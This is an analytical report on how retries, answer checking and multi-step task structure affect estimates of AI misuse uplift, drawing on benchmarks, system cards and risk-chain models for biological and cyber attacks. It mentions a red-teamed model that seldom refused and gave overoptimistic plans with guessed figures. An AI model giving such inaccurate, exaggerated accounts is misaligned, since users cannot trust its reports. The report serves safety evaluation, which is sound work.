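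Retrying can change which model looks more capable. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave models four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required repairing security flaws in software. Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, compared with 132 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 at least once, compared with 182 for Astra. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.6 points below Astra with one attempt and slightly above it with four.

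*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar change with questions about laboratory protocols, which graders scored with partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were indistinguishable with one answer per question, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead when only the best of ten answers counted. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, earned 59.2% of the credit on average, and even its best answer out of ten earned only about three quarters.

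### Reliable and lucky successes in biology

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) compares how consistently models answer questions that human experts could and could not solve. The test has 99 questions about real biological data, such as which human organ a set of cells came from. Up to five experts tried each question. At least one expert succeeded on each of 76 questions, leaving 23 that none of them solved. Each model had five tries at every question.

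Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions that experts had solved and 23.5% on those they had not. Its successes on the harder questions were also much less consistent:

| | Solved in at least 4 of 5 tries | Solved in only 1 or 2 of 5 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, questions experts solved | 86% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6, questions experts did not solve | 44% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6, questions experts solved | 75% | 9% |
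| Sonnet 4.6, questions experts did not solve | 22% | 56% |

The percentages are of the questions each model solved at least once. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote this part of the analysis, and the staff behind the post thought it was sound. According to the analysis, a model that solves a question once in five tries probably found a lucky line of reasoning that it cannot consistently find again.

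It is fair for a scientist who plans to ask once to call such a success lucky, but that luck is still valuable to a user who plans to ask many times. If the model really had a 20% chance on each try, 20 tries would produce at least one correct answer almost 99% of the time. The analysis suggests that new abilities may first appear as occasional successes at the edge of what a model can do, where a developer would most want to notice them.

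This result should be interpreted cautiously. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly would still succeed at least once in five tries about 23% of the time, so one success in five doesn't show that p is 20%. Opus 4.6 apparently solved only nine of the hardest questions, so each 44% in the table represents four questions. When a question has few plausible answers, as with human organs, some isolated successes may be guesses.

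### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators never see p itself. They see a count of successes, and the obvious approach is to put the observed success rate into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased result and introduced the estimator that is now standard. Evaluators make n attempts at a task, where n is at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all the possible groups of k attempts contains no success:

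estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The evaluators do this for each task and then average across tasks.

OpenAI's retired hacking challenges gave models 16 attempts at each challenge and were scored by pass@12. Suppose a model solved a challenge in only one of the 16 attempts. A random selection of 12 attempts would include the successful one with probability 12/16, so the pass@12 estimate is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1/16 into the simple formula gives only 54%. The simple formula's estimates are too low on average because pass@k levels off as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

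With two successes in 16 attempts, the standard estimate of the chance of success with retries is already 95%. Such estimates are accurate when averaged over many challenges, but the estimate for a single challenge depends on one or two successes. The estimate is also zero whenever the evaluators saw no success. A task with a success rate of 0.1% would look impossible in about 90% of evaluations that made 100 attempts, though a user who made 3,000 attempts would probably solve it.

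### What thousands of attempts achieved

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three of them, Codex's success rates per attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first, and would have about an 84% chance of solving the second and about a 5% chance of solving the third.

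The best settings also depended on the number of attempts. With one of the smaller models, low randomness worked best for a single attempt and much higher randomness worked best for 100, because more varied answers were more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who uses the best settings for a single attempt may therefore underestimate what a persistent user could get from the model.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested retrying with many more attempts. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more problems than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model, at about a fifth of the total price.

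The same work shows that retrying has limits. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. That is more than a 300-fold increase, but the model still failed on about 93% of the set. The Pythia models, which had less training on code, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts.

These results fall far short of what the average success rates would suggest. The DeepSeek model left 44% of the software problems unsolved after 250 attempts. If it had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 27 attempts would have solved 99% of them.

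### Why the average follows a power law

The gap comes from the mixture of easy and hard tasks. On a single task with a 10% chance of success per attempt, each further attempt multiplies the probability that every attempt has failed by 0.9, which is exponential decline. A power law declines more slowly. In the simplest case, cutting the share of unsolved tasks to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts.

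Averaging many exponential curves can produce a power law. Suppose, as an idealized case, that tasks have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average of (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task fail, is then 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every task had a success rate of 50% instead, the average on a single attempt would be the same, but nine attempts would leave only about 0.2% unsolved. In the mixed set, the easy tasks are solved early, so after many attempts nearly all the remaining tasks have tiny success rates and each new attempt solves few of them.

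Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in the earlier data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed an exponential curve, while the average followed a power law. They tracked the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the unsolved share once most problems have been solved. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the power law appears only when the problems' success rates follow a power-law distribution near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a similar law directly for the unsolved share.

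The distribution of success rates also helps with forecasting. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues used it to estimate how steeply the average success rate would rise with retries, and they needed at most a hundredth of the computing that the usual method required.

For misuse, the curve for a single task is often more relevant than the average across tasks, because someone with one particular goal has a chance of success that follows the exponential curve for that goal. Even if the hundredth attempt adds almost nothing to the average score on a benchmark, the benchmark may contain tasks where the chance of success rises from 2% with one attempt to 87% with a hundred.

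### Correlated failures

The formula for pass@k also fails if attempts at the same task share a cause of failure. For example, the user may have included a wrong detail in the request, so every attempt starts from the same mistake, or the model may have learned something false that it repeats each time.

In an invented example, a user's request has a 50% chance of containing an error that makes every attempt fail. Without the error, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt therefore succeeds 5% of the time, just like the one-in-twenty model. Twenty independent attempts at 5% would produce at least one success 64% of the time, but here 20 attempts do so only 44% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above 50%. In the extreme case, where all attempts succeed or fail together, pass@k equals p for any number of attempts.

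*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators have to justify assuming that responses are independent, and that running more tests is not enough to do so. If responses share a context or stored data, 2,000 of them may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested the assumption on repeated passes through sets of questions. Independence failed in three runs that shared prompts or random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). But across the 12 runs it checked, the number of correct answers varied from pass to pass about as much as expected under independence, so a simple count of successes can miss dependence between responses.

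Users can often reduce the correlation between attempts by changing the request or the model. In the invented example, 20 failures in a row raise the probability that the request contains an error from 50% to about 89%, so a sensible user would rewrite it. Of the 68 *CWE-bench* tasks that Astra failed on all four attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 at least once. A developer that tests only its own model with one fixed prompt could miss successes that come from these changes.

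Retrying can work better than the formula predicts if the agent learns from its mistakes. An agent that reads an error message and changes its approach may be more likely to succeed on its second attempt than on its first. Pass@k for identical, independent attempts therefore isn't an upper limit on a persistent user's chance of success.

### Cost per success

The average number of attempts also gives a price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the formula

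cost per success = cost per attempt / p

If the chance of success is zero, the expected cost of a success is infinite. If, for example, an attempt costs $3 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $60 on average, compared with $3 for a model that always works. That difference would matter to a company that needs thousands of successes, but it may matter little to someone who needs only one, especially if the alternative is to hire an expert for $500. Erol and colleagues similarly compare the cost of a model's success with the price of a qualified human.

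When tasks vary in difficulty, the average number of attempts per success rises as users keep retrying their failures. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% rate. One attempt at each task solves half of them, which is an average of two attempts per success. Nine-tenths of the failures are on the harder tasks, so retrying each failure once raises the solved share only to 59%, and the average rises to about 2.5 attempts per success. If every task had a 50% success rate, retrying each failure once would raise the solved share to 75%, and the average would stay at two.

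Huang also calculated real prices from four recorded runs of a GPT-5 coding agent on 500 software tasks. With one attempt, the agent completed 59.7% of the tasks at about $0.70 per completed task. With up to four attempts, it completed 70.0% at about $1.32 per completed task. Each extra task completed by retrying cost more than this average, at about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth.

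A user with a single task doesn't know in advance whether it is easy or hard. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, which raises the expected cost of continuing. But at a few dollars per success, that increase would hardly discourage anyone who badly wanted the result.

An attempt often takes more than the money to run the model. It may also use up materials or time, and some attempts carry a risk of being caught. Suppose an answer costs $1 and is right 5% of the time. If a computer can test each answer for one cent, a success costs about $20 on average. If each answer needs a $500 laboratory experiment, the average is about $10,000.

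## Can the user tell a correct answer from a wrong one?

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, even if the user couldn't have told which one. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, for example, the graders scored all ten answers against a list of what a good answer should contain and kept the highest score. A real user has no such list. Someone who collects twenty answers from the one-in-twenty model and picks one at random has a 5% chance of being right, the same as if they had asked once.

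### How much a check improves the odds

A check can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. Let s be the chance that it accepts a correct output and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A share p of all outputs is correct, and the check accepts ps of the total from that group. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and it accepts (1 − p)f from those. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

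ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of outputs are correct (p), and that the user's check accepts 90% of correct outputs (s) and 10% of wrong ones (f). Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The check accepts 45 correct outputs and 95 wrong ones, so only about 32% of what it accepts is correct, even though it classifies 90% of outputs correctly. Reducing f to 1% would raise that share to about 83%, while raising s to 100% and leaving f at 10% would raise it only to about 34%.

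A check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by s/f. The rarer success is, the stricter the check has to be. If a model succeeds one time in a thousand, 92% of the outputs that pass even the check with f = 1% would be wrong.

### Why more attempts cannot fix a poor check

A user who keeps trying until the check accepts something will eventually have an accepted answer, but it is no more likely to be correct than any other accepted answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after k attempts, for a user who acts on one accepted output chosen at random. In the notation used here, it is

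(ps / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^k), where A = ps + (1 − p)f

A is the share of all outputs that the check accepts. The first factor is the share from the previous formula, which doesn't change with more attempts. The second factor is the chance that the check accepts at least one output, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. The table shows the result for p = 5% and s = 90%.

| Chance of accepting a wrong output (f) | Correct answer after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | Upper limit |
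|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| 1% | 35% | 82% | 83% |
| 0% | 37% | 99% | 100% |

A user who could always tell a correct answer from a wrong one would find it worth making 100 attempts at any of these values of p and s, but a user whose check accepts half of all wrong answers gains almost nothing after the first few attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this limit with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems and accepted any solution that passed the problem's ordinary tests. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, an error the ordinary tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Several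 weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that when accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they studied, even if computing was free. Easy problems yield a correct program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

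The value of f also depends on the model. Using the same kind of programming test, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are presumably closer to being right. A check that worked well on an older model may therefore let through a larger share of a newer model's errors.

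A user who cannot check the answers might ask many times and take the most common one. This works badly when correct answers are rare, because the most common answer is then usually wrong. Iyengar reports that on a set of mathematics problems, this kind of voting stayed near 43% correct for a small Llama model, although the model found the correct answer at least once on 98% of the problems.

The limit applies to someone who has to act on a single accepted answer. Someone who can try several, and will eventually see which one worked, can get past it, and even a poor check then saves money. In the earlier example with $1 answers and $500 experiments, testing every answer cost about $10,000 per success. If a free check with s = 90% and f = 10% first removes most of the wrong answers, the user needs about three experiments per success instead of twenty, and the cost falls to about $1,600.

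### How checks differ between fields

Mathematics has the closest thing to a perfect check. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean can go through a program that accepts it only if every step follows. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, counts a problem as solved exactly when such a program accepts the proof. It describes an earlier project in which an agent worked through 353 formalized problems and resolved nine. A success rate below 3% was still useful, because nobody had to read the failures. (A person does have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.)

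Checking arguments in ordinary language takes far more human work. In a separate project, an AI system screened 700 problems listed as open, and human experts then had to evaluate its findings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the 13 resulting successes as a proof rate, partly because some were solutions the system had found in existing literature.

Users can usually check software quickly too. A program runs or crashes, and an attempted break-in gains access or doesn't. A computer can repeat the test thousands of times for very little money. The main weakness is that the test system may differ from the real target. Astra, for instance, had to adapt its first browser attack before it worked on the official release. Testing on the real target avoids this problem, but the owner may notice.

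Biology is slower, since an experiment can take days or weeks. Its failures are also harder to interpret, because a bad result may mean that the instructions were wrong, a material had spoiled or the experimenter made a mistake. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of how well people and models can work out the cause. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, introduced errors and described the failures that followed. Twelve independent experts with PhDs then tried to identify what had gone wrong. This is the test of unpublished protocols that OpenAI later gave to Astra, which did better than most of the experts but still got about half of the questions wrong.

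An experiment tests the user's skill as well as the model's advice. If a novice succeeds only one time in five when following a correct procedure, s is 20%, and the novice will discard most correct advice as if it were wrong. At p = 5%, the chance of a visible success falls to 1% per attempt, so the novice needs 100 experiments on average instead of 20.

### Experiments as the filter

Legitimate research shows how much a model can achieve when skilled people test its suggestions well. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a routine cloning protocol, which puts a piece of DNA into bacteria so that they copy it. They chose a harmless system with a clear measure of success, the number of bacterial colonies that grew compared with the standard method. Each cycle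 took only one or two days.

GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations per round on the first half of the protocol. Scientists carried them out, counted the colonies and gave the model the best results before the next round. They gave it no advice apart from answering clarifying questions. They tested 44 variations over five rounds. For the second half of the protocol, they tested 13 proposals in a single round and kept the best.

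The best changes to the two halves improved efficiency 2.6-fold and 36-fold separately, and 79-fold together. The scientists confirmed these results with three repeated experiments and by sequencing the DNA. GPT-5 didn't have to be right every time, because the scientists used experiments to rule out its weaker ideas.

The first round of filtering was unreliable. The scientists measured each variation only once, and when they retested the top eight from the first half, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" pattern in which one lucky measurement could carry a family of variations into later rounds. The scientists caught this by repeating the experiments. If they had relied on single measurements, they would have been left with several false successes.

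The comparison with the standard method also mattered. A robot running one of the improved protocols produced about a tenth as many colonies as the human scientists did. But its improvement over the standard method, which it had also run, was 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold that people got. Without that comparison, the low count could easily have looked like evidence against a good protocol. A beginner may not know that the comparison is necessary, and many biological tasks have no result that is as easy to count.

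### Errors that only some users catch

People can't test every suggestion, so they often have to judge a plan by reading it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how experts and non-experts tried to develop dangerous scenarios with an early version of Mythos 5.1 that seldom refused. The model's first plans were optimistic. It dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily changed the plan. Reviewers found quantities off by a factor of ten, figures that turned out to be guesses, and exaggerated claims about what a design could do.

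Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while other users carried them forward. Anthropic cited this kind of mistake when it decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. The company adds that the problems may be worse in the version it used for this testing than in the one it released.

The same model can therefore be unreliable for a novice and usable for an expert. For the same p in the table above, a user who accepts half of all wrong answers can never get above 9%, while one who accepts only 1% of them can reach 83%. The expert may also get a higher p by asking better questions. Anthropic science fellows who took part in the testing found that they needed their expertise to frame questions that produced useful information. The reviewers still judged their plans only marginally feasible.

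It is less clear how much expertise a user needs. Anthropic also describes an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, partly because they noticed technical details the model had not mentioned, such as a conflict between resistance genes. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. General training in biology may be enough to catch most of the important errors in a task like this one. The exercise provides little evidence about novices, since every team had a trained biologist.

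Experts also disagreed about how useful the model was. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero, meaning it added nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. With only three ratings, the difference could come from the users, their tasks or chance.

A developer that tests a model only with novices could conclude that it is too unreliable to be dangerous, even though experts can already use it. The model may help experts less than novices, because experts can do more alone, but it can still help them a lot. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its earlier model Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

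### A second model as the check

A novice who can't judge an answer could ask another model to do it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to graduate-level science. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different family (a separately developed line of models). Strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had produced. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic.

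However, errors are correlated even between different companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This agreement was stronger among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

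A panel of judges has the same weakness. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 51% of the wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted slightly, to 53%. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same method cut that share by a quarter and raised the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

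The answers in that analysis came from a 2024 model, and newer judges may be more accurate. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes, even when the researchers switched to each company's more advanced models.

The evidence on laboratory protocols is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that the best models already outperformed human experts at finding and correcting deliberate errors in biological procedures. A novice may therefore get a better check from a model than from most people they could ask, but that check could still be poor, since the human experts in such tests often fail too.

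In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how well models separate sound protocols from faulty ones, using 2,649 short procedures from ordinary biology. They also trained a small specialized checker, BioPRM, to do this. The first two columns of numbers below come from their results. The last two come from applying the filtering formula to a hypothetical case in which 5% of the protocols are sound and an experiment always shows whether a protocol works.

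| Checker | Sound protocols accepted (s) | Faulty protocols accepted (f) | Accepted protocols that are sound | Experiments per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57% | 25% | 11% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 24% | 10% | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 90% | 49% | 9% | 11 |
| BioPRM | 91% | 20% | 19% | 5 |

A novice would still have to test any protocol these checkers accept before trusting it, because even with the best checker, four out of five accepted protocols would be faulty. But the general models would roughly halve the number of experiments needed, and the specialized checker would cut it to about a quarter.

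Both results could be different outside the test. The comparison left out the strongest models of 2026, which might do better. But language models created the faulty protocols by altering sound ones, and Shao and colleagues trained their checker on errors made the same way. Mistakes in a model's own protocols may be harder to find, particularly if the checker is prone to the same errors.

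## What happens when a task has many steps or several partial sources of help?

Most serious misuse would take many steps, and a failure at one of them can ruin the rest. Suppose a task has eight steps and a person using a model has a 70% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all eight is 0.7^8, or about 6%. A model that looks fairly dependable on each step can therefore be almost useless for the whole task.

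Now suppose the person can perfectly check the result of every step and try each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The chance of completing all eight steps is then 0.973^8, or about 80%, although the model is no more reliable on each try than before.

### Retrying a step or the whole task

Three tries at the whole task would help much less, producing a complete success only about 16% of the time. The person would need 27 full runs to reach 80%.

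Retrying single steps gives a large gain only if the person can tell which step failed and repeat it without starting over. The table shows the average amount of work the same invented task takes if the person never gives up.

| After a failed step, the person... | Average number of steps attempted before success |
|---|---|
| finishes the run, discovers the failure at the end and starts again | 139 |
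| notices at once but has to start again from the beginning | 54 |
| notices at once and repeats only that step | 11 |

People working with software can often save their progress before each step and return to it, but in a laboratory, a failed step may use up material that took all the earlier steps to make. Some steps also allow only one try, perhaps because a failure would alert the police. If one of the eight steps allows only one try, the chance of success falls from 80% to 58%. A check that accepts 10% of failed steps also limits the chance of success, to about 71% however many tries the person makes.

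Splitting up a task can help even someone who has no way to check the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would usually fail within the first few hundred. The system asked for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models.

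If a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, it wins by a lead of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 70% and the winning answer must lead by five votes, voting gets a step right 98.6% of the time, which would raise the chance of completing the eight-step task to about 89%. Voting on complete solutions would be much less promising, since only 6% of them are correct. Voting also requires answers that a computer can compare, and it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

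### When steps are not independent

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that gains in per-step accuracy also compound over long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. A small improvement on short tests can therefore mean that a model goes from unreliable to fairly reliable on long tasks.

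This calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by asking models to keep a running total, with the numbers and instructions supplied. One of the better models, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of reaching the end of the fifteenth turn without an error. Models were more likely to make mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

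Multiplying the average success rates for each step can underestimate how many people finish a task, because people differ in skill. Suppose half of all users complete each step 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but about 33% of users would complete all eight steps on their first run, not 6%, and nearly all of them would come from the skilled half. An average success rate for each step is therefore a poor guide to a threat that depends on the most capable users.

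### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used similar arithmetic to model a biological attack as a chain of necessary steps, where failure at any step stops the attack. They assumed that powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step. When the chain is long, a successful attack in their model would probably come from a powerful actor, because weak actors rarely complete every step. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

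Suppose a task has ten steps. One well-equipped team completes each step 90% of the time, while 100 individuals working separately each do so 50% of the time. The team has a 35% chance of completing the task, and the individuals would average only 0.1 successes in total. If a model reliably took over six of the steps, the team's chance would rise to 66%, while the individuals would average about six successes. The model would therefore help the individuals far more than the team.

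Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. The chance of completing the whole task cannot exceed the chance of completing its hardest step. The next table shows this for an invented task with three easy steps (90% each) and one hard step (1%).

| Help from the model | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
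| Raises one easy step to 100% | 0.8% |
| Raises all three easy steps to 100% | 1.0% |
| Raises the hard step to 10% | 7.3% |
| Raises the hard step to 50% | 36% |

If the person has no chance of completing the hard step, help with the other steps makes no difference. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) therefore suggested paying more attention to AI's effect on the hard steps of a biological attack than on the steps that are already easy. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) applied the same idea to cybersecurity. It used records of real attacks and experts' estimates of cost to find the bottlenecks, and recommended concentrating evaluations there.

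However, help with a step other than the hardest can still be a large uplift. If a model raises the chance of completing one step from 5% to 50%, the whole task becomes ten times as likely to succeed, however difficult the remaining steps are. When those steps are very hard, the absolute increase in the chance of success is tiny for one person, but the total increase across many people may not be.

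*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how future AI that helps with both laboratory skills and planning would affect attempts by individuals and very small groups to start an epidemic. In its scenario, the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could make a virus in a laboratory rises from about 1% to about 11%. Nearly nine in ten still couldn't, but about 20 million people have such degrees, so roughly two million more would have the ability, although hardly any would want to use it.

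Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges were wide, 0.02% to 1.4% for the first figure and 0.15% to 13% for the second. The median estimates from eleven outside experts and forecasters were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. These numbers depend heavily on judgment, but they show how help that fails most people could still increase a risk several times.

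In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about quantifying biological risk and conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a quantitative threshold. They accept that even a great deal of help with information may barely raise the total risk while the practical steps remain difficult. But they call this reassurance time-limited, because design tools and laboratory automation are making some of those steps easier.

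They also warn that assuming each step can be completed in only one way can understate the risk. If a person can try two independent routes, with 30% and 40% chances of success, the chance that at least one works is 58%. Showing that a model is poor at one route therefore doesn't show that the step will stop anyone.

### Combining people, tools and models

A partial capability becomes more dangerous when something else can help with the steps it often fails. Suppose a task has two steps. One model completes the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Each has a 9% chance of completing the task alone. A person who uses the better model for each step has an 81% chance. If both models were weak at the same step, combining them would help much less.

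A person may supply the missing part. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026, most experts developed a harmful plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. Several experts thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, although one cautioned that they might have missed its errors there.

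Specialized tools can fill other gaps. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a protein design model with a freely downloadable version, could make four of the seven steps in a biological risk chain easier. ESM3 doesn't communicate in ordinary language and is hard to use without training in biology, but a language model without working safeguards could supply much of the missing knowledge.

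Researchers disagree about whether easing only some of the steps matters. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues (2025) hold that a biological tool would have to "unilaterally affect the chain" to add meaningfully to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. In a hypothetical chain of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, raising four of them to 80% increases the overall chance from 0.8% to 5.1%. If one of the other three steps has only a 0.1% chance, the same help still multiplies the overall chance by about 6.6, but only to about 0.01%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard the remaining steps are, so counting the steps a tool eases cannot settle it.

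A model also has to use a tool well to benefit from it. Anthropic gave several models a prediction task from gene therapy research, sometimes with extra data that could mislead them. Earlier Claude models did worse with some of the extra data than without it. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, stayed accurate throughout, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment. A test in which a tool doesn't help an older model is therefore little evidence of what a newer model could do with the same tool.

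The remaining help can also come from a second language model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models together even when each is safe on its own. It would be unreasonable to blame one model for everything a combination can do. A fairer measure of a new model's uplift compares what people can achieve with and without it when they have all the other available tools and models.

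### Meeting either requirement but not both

Partial success can be hard to classify. Anthropic reported that in one automated test related to CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, Mythos Preview could meet either of two design requirements but could not reliably meet both in the same design. Claude Opus 4.6 had shown the same pattern.

Adding these separate passes together would be a mistake. Two people can each complete one step of a project and pass the work on, but two designs that each meet a different requirement do not make one design that meets both. For example, an architect who can draw a cheap house and a fireproof house may not be able to draw a house that is both.

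Separate success rates for two requirements also leave the rate of meeting both very uncertain. If a model meets each requirement half the time, it might meet both half the time or never. If the two results are independent, it meets both 25% of the time, and ten attempts would produce at least one complete success 94% of the time. If the requirements conflict so that meeting one always means failing the other, retrying won't help. A result of "not reliably both" could still include occasional successes, so evaluators need to count how often the same output meets every requirement.

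Anthropic later reported how often models met all the criteria at once in this test, which by then had five. Mythos 5 did so on two of ten test cases in June, and Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 did so on one of ten. Even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern required success on all ten. All the models got top marks on two of the criteria, so averaging the five scores would have made them look closer to complete success than they were.

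Even so, the separate passes are relevant to a threshold based on whether a model can "significantly help". They show which part of the work a user would still have to do, and an expert or specialized tool might be able to repair a nearly correct design. They are much weaker evidence that a model can replace an expert, since much of an expert's job is resolving conflicts between requirements. A reasonable policy would treat separate passes as a reason to test the combined task with realistic help available, and would count them as full success only if users could put the parts together.

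Anthropic applied safeguards for CB-1 to Mythos Preview despite this result, because other evidence suggested the model could give specific, useful help. It now plans to retire the test. The test's automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and accept some that would not, so even a joint pass is doubtful evidence of real success.

### The skill of joining steps

A list of steps can make a project look easier than it is, because someone also has to choose the steps, make each result suit the next step, and notice when a late problem began much earlier. A person who could pass an exam on each step might still be unable to run the project.

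Good evidence supports this objection. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at either looking up a number or adding numbers than at doing both together. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into suitable steps, and left open how a system could find the best division itself. *LEAD* (2026) also found that models needed a long task divided up to work through it reliably, and looked for a division that was neither too fine nor too coarse. Anthropic reported that, in biology, Mythos 5 failed to account for how errors compound across a long program of work and lost track of constraints during long sessions.

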